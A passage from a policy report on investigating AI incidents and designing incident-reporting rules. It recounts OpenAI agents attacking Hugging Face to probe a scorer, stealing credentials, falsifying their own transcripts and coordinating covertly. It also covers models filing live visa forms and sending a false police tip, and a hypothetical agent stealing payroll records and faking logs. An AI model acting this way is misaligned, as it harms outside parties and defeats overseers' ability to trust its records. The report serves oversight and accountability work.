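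The agents' motives are harder to establish. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 as expressing interest in the scorer and 89 as expressing interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many expressed both. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

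The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but there is a better reason to believe their account. They told Fortune that the agents could already produce the flag for any task before they attacked, so they had little use for a stolen one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A developer who accepted OpenAI's description might respond by hiding the answers better, but these agents would still have had reason to fool the scorer.

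These are the agents' stated motives, which may not be their real ones. But the agents do not seem to have written their reasoning for an audience, and a search found no attempts to manipulate it. Many wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task but carried on with it. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

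Critics argue that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and supplied the data. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100. Future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, while the company gets credit for inviting outsiders in. Critics contrast this with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

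Some argue that the investigators should have withdrawn. The agents were already coordinating before the main period under review, so an inquiry limited to that period could not explain how the coordination began.

The investigators disclose most of these limits themselves. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. This assurance is useful because readers cannot assess deleted passages. But the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions, but say that awareness of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction.

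The investigators argue that such terms are worth accepting because no company had to let them in. METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" and credits OpenAI with providing more time and data than it had first agreed to. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, possibly the last. If that is right, an incomplete account within weeks is more useful than a thorough one years later.

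The critics are right about independence, since OpenAI controlled too much of the process for readers to treat METR's report like the findings of a public accident investigator. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would have had less information. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omits the agents' prompt, code snippets and the "chilling" messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. METR's report includes dozens of messages, and only METR reports that agents succeeded in falsifying the transcripts.

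That discovery also supports the critics' main point, because the investigators made it on a visit that OpenAI did not have to offer. A company that expected embarrassing results could have ended the inquiry after two days, and the public would not have known what the inquiry had missed.

In late July, before the inquiry began, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them. Reviewers could assess an investigation properly only if the company had kept good records from the start.

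### Signing records outside the agent's reach

One proposal made after the reports came out would have the software that runs an agent's commands sign each record as it creates it, using a secret key that the agent could not obtain. The software would also timestamp the records, link them in a hash chain and store them where a reset could not delete them.

This would have spared the investigators from having to estimate when each action happened, and a reset would not have left gaps. They could also have checked for later editing instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

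A signature, like a hash chain, does not show whether a record was false from the start. The agents' tool records were, and signing them would have made them more convincing. The software that observes and signs each action therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot alter, even after the agent has taken over the machine it is working on.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from the company's central store on 19 July, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If OpenAI had kept the key for signing records there, the agents could have taken it too. Hardware that signs records without releasing the key would be safer. Regular copies held by another organisation would let investigators detect whether the agents or the company had later changed the records.

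The agents had a similar problem on their own message board, where anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Agents then began signing important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and had signed 429 messages in total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

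## Reporting rules for advanced AI incidents

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access. Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority, whether or not the company wants outside scrutiny. But the company writes the report itself, and the authority cannot check it without the logs.

### What companies must report

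California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. They define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. The New York version, which the insurance publisher IRMI reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
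- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has yet come to harm.

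The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the second duty. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, shows that the code requires much more detail than either state law.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a non-binding common format for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria that governments can adapt to their own laws.

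| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Must anyone keep logs or admit investigators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use of the model | No |
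| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items | Not under the reporting rules |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | National market surveillance authority | Left to guidance | Automatic logs for at least six months, once that duty applies. Authorities can demand documents and sometimes source code |
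| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | EU AI Office | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and root cause | Incident documentation for five years under the code. The European Commission can demand information and access to the model |
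| OECD framework | An AI incident | None | Whichever body a country chooses | Up to 29 criteria | No |

The high-risk rules also require a developer to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's causes. Neither state law has an equivalent.

### What a regulator would hold on day 15

Suppose a Californian company uses an AI agent for routine maintenance on its software. The company also sells the underlying model in New York and the EU, and it has signed the EU code. The agent finds a password for a payroll firm's server, copies 40,000 people's records, and then falsifies its own tool records so that the company's monitoring software shows only maintenance work. An engineer discovers this on 1 March 2027. Nobody has been physically harmed.

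In California, the company would have to report the incident only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its lawyers could argue that stealing payroll records falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. A safety researcher could reply that an agent able to hide this break-in could hide a much worse one. The company first decides whether to report. If it does, the Office of Emergency Services will have the four required items, which could fit on one page, on day 15. Otherwise, the office will probably have nothing. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

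New York would receive the same report by about day three. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's. Early reporting helps if the agent is still active, but three days is very little time to work out what happened when the agent has falsified its own records.

Early reports are therefore likely to contain mistakes. Suppose the company learns in April that 200 agents took part, not just one. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers more information "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

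The EU AI Office would have the most information. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the office should have a first report by 6 March, covering the timeline, the harm and the model's role. The root cause could still be missing on day 15, because the first update would not be due for at least another two weeks. A later update would have to include the April discovery. The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems would not apply, since software maintenance is not a high-risk use. OpenAI has already used the EU's reporting system once, for an incident involving a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

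Under the OECD framework, no regulator would have anything unless a country had turned the format into law.

None of these authorities would automatically have the agent's transcript. The European Commission could demand information and access to the model, but it would get the transcript only if it knew to ask for it and the company had kept it. In the United States, a possible lawsuit from the payroll firm might do more than either state law to save the evidence, because once the company expects to be sued, it has to preserve relevant records, including the transcript.

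### Incidents below the legal threshold

Two incidents show what the state definitions leave out. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident seems to meet the state definitions, because nobody was killed or injured. The false tip did deceive someone, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act count deception only when the developer is the target.

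The tip also shows a weakness in the deadlines. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so an agent that hides its actions delays the report. A company that deleted test transcripts after 30 days would have had no transcript left to examine by late September.

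That month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published broader guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions. The payroll theft would clearly qualify, and the visa applications probably would too.

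The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the incident's root cause before restarting the agents. These practices are much closer to what an investigator needs than the state laws are, but all ten are voluntary. The White House's AI task force has separately said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the task force only began designing a disclosure process in mid-October. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed as future work both evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

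The agencies also want companies to share near misses, and there are many to collect. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. The companies supplied much of that information voluntarily. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and weapons threats, but keep near-miss reports voluntary. That division is sensible because a company can easily decide that an embarrassing event did not qualify as a near miss, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

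### How aviation separates learning from blame

People who want better AI investigations often cite aviation. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause. Its staff can enter the site, examine the wreckage, inspect company records and issue subpoenas. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine the airline or ground its aircraft. A separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes and enforces the rules.

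Congress has also barred anyone from using the board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. If a passenger's widow sues the airline, her lawyers cannot show the jury the board's conclusion about the probable cause, but they can use facts its investigators gathered, such as measurements and maintenance records. An airline therefore gains little protection by cooperating if the facts are against it.

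Airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The voice recorder captures the pilots' private conversation, so the law bars the board from releasing the audio to the public. The board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead.

Pilots report near misses through the confidential NASA scheme mentioned earlier. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

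This system still depends on someone keeping the records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing told the NTSB that it could not find any record of its staff removing and refitting the panel, and the factory's security video had also been overwritten. The NTSB had the legal powers it needed but still could not find out who had done the work. Congress responded to the recorder problem by requiring new aircraft to carry recorders that keep 25 hours of sound.

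### Protected patient-safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a similar protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a registered patient safety organisation, which collects analyses from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Patients' lawyers usually cannot obtain that analysis. The Act does not protect the original medical record, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

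In the apixaban case, the hospital could use this channel to analyse why the discharge summary left out the drug. The family could still obtain the summary and the prescription, but probably not the safety team's conclusions.

The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida have both held that a hospital cannot use the Act to withhold reports that state law requires it to make. If a law protected AI companies' internal analysis, courts would also have to decide where that protection ends, because companies would have a reason to label as much as possible as internal analysis.

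### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Investigators can usually trust what a flight recorder captured, even if a pilot later cut its power. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, put false entries into their own transcripts. In a post of 6 October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe their agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. Later that month it reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. An AI version of the flight recorder would need defences against the system it records, which aviation engineers have never had to design because aircraft do not tamper with their recorders.

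Privacy is also harder to protect. A voice recorder holds the conversation of a few crew members who know it is there, while a popular chatbot's transcripts can hold the medical and financial secrets of millions of people who have nothing to do with an incident. This is less of a concern in incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened in testing, where most of the text comes from the company and its agents. Even those transcripts can contain stolen data. If the agent in the hypothetical case printed the payroll records as it copied them, an investigator who received the transcript would receive the records too. The NTSB's practice of letting investigators see everything and the public see the relevant parts is a reasonable model.

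Of all the parts of the aviation system, protection from blame could do the most damage if governments copied it carelessly. The NASA scheme mainly protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and pilots have a strong personal interest in flying safely. In AI, the reporter would often be a company that could have prevented the incident. Suppose the payroll theft followed three earlier warnings that managers ignored to meet a launch date. Broad immunity would reward them for reporting harm they had knowingly risked. A narrower rule could protect the company's analysis and its reports of near misses, but leave the logs, the warnings and the managers' replies available to courts.

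Anonymity would also be difficult. Any of thousands of pilots might have filed a given report about a missed radio call, but only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, so a reader could often guess which one had filed a report, especially if it described an unusual product. Confidentiality would have to come from limiting who sees the reports. SB 53 partly does this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, but the exemption also stops outsiders from checking them.

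*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the goal of a reporting system as a separate design choice. A state that wants to punish breaches needs compulsory reports that name the company, but one that wants to learn about near misses can let companies report voluntarily and in confidence. Under SB 53, officials receive one short report that they may use for either purpose, so a company has little reason to include more than the minimum.

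### Who should investigate

The company is best placed to start the investigation because it has the model, the logs and the engineers who built the system, and it has to stop the agents before anyone can study them. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore assign most of the evidence collection to the organisation running the agents. But the company also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

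The Decoder reports that METR's call for independent investigations, published on 28 July 2026, also lists what the researchers should try to find out. They would first determine what the agents did, which safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

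For this, the researchers would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour.

In the most thorough investigations, the company would also retrain the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this work could take weeks or months and suggests that smaller inquiries could be used to publish the basic facts sooner.

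Its own inquiry at OpenAI a few weeks later fell well short of this list, and METR had no means of insisting on more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer arrangement in September. Evaluators from groups such as METR would work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) because Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time, and because METR has close social ties to the companies and too few staff. The first objection is the most serious, since a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The social ties are also a problem, though METR discloses them, and the few people who can investigate frontier models have often worked alongside the people who build them.

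Other groups want the law to compel access. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders in September that audits of AI models must be "both mandatory and conducted independently." Six House members from both parties have proposed security audits by firms that the Commerce Department would accredit, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Regular audits could find weak logging before an incident, but they would not replace an investigation afterwards.

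A public investigator would have to compete with AI companies for staff and would need secure computers powerful enough to run the models. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB deals with this delay by publishing a preliminary report, usually within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same.

The strongest arrangement would give a public body the legal powers and let it appoint outside researchers to do much of the technical work. METR's staff would then have the access they asked for in July, and OpenAI could not choose the dates or edit the report. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. But the Commission is also the regulator, so a company that helps its experts may be helping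 to build a case against itself. The NTSB avoids that problem by leaving enforcement to the FAA.

### What companies write down when they expect a lawsuit

Officials and victims are already asking for incident records. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI about the July attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, then gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 30 September his subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI," where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

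SB 53 lets California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A company's lawyers will therefore review a draft report with a future lawsuit or prosecution in mind.

Nobody has yet measured how this affects AI companies, but there is good evidence from data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach to keep the findings out of court. Some tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, or not to write a report at all. The company's own security staff may then never learn exactly what went wrong.

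Court rulings encourage this caution. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers' lawyers the forensic report it had commissioned after a data breach. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit, so the report was not protected as work product. The ruling helped the customers, but other companies learned from it to put less in writing.

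An AI company's lawyers could likewise tell its engineers to discuss an incident by phone and leave the root cause out of the written report. They would find it harder to control what the transcripts contain, because software records those before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Deleting them afterwards could lead to an adverse inference, as it did for Harp. But a company can lawfully reduce its legal risk by deciding in advance to keep transcripts for only a few days. Protecting its written analysis would not remove the incentive to do this, since the other side could still obtain any transcripts it kept. To prevent it, a law would have to set a minimum retention period for transcripts, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act's reporting rules set one.
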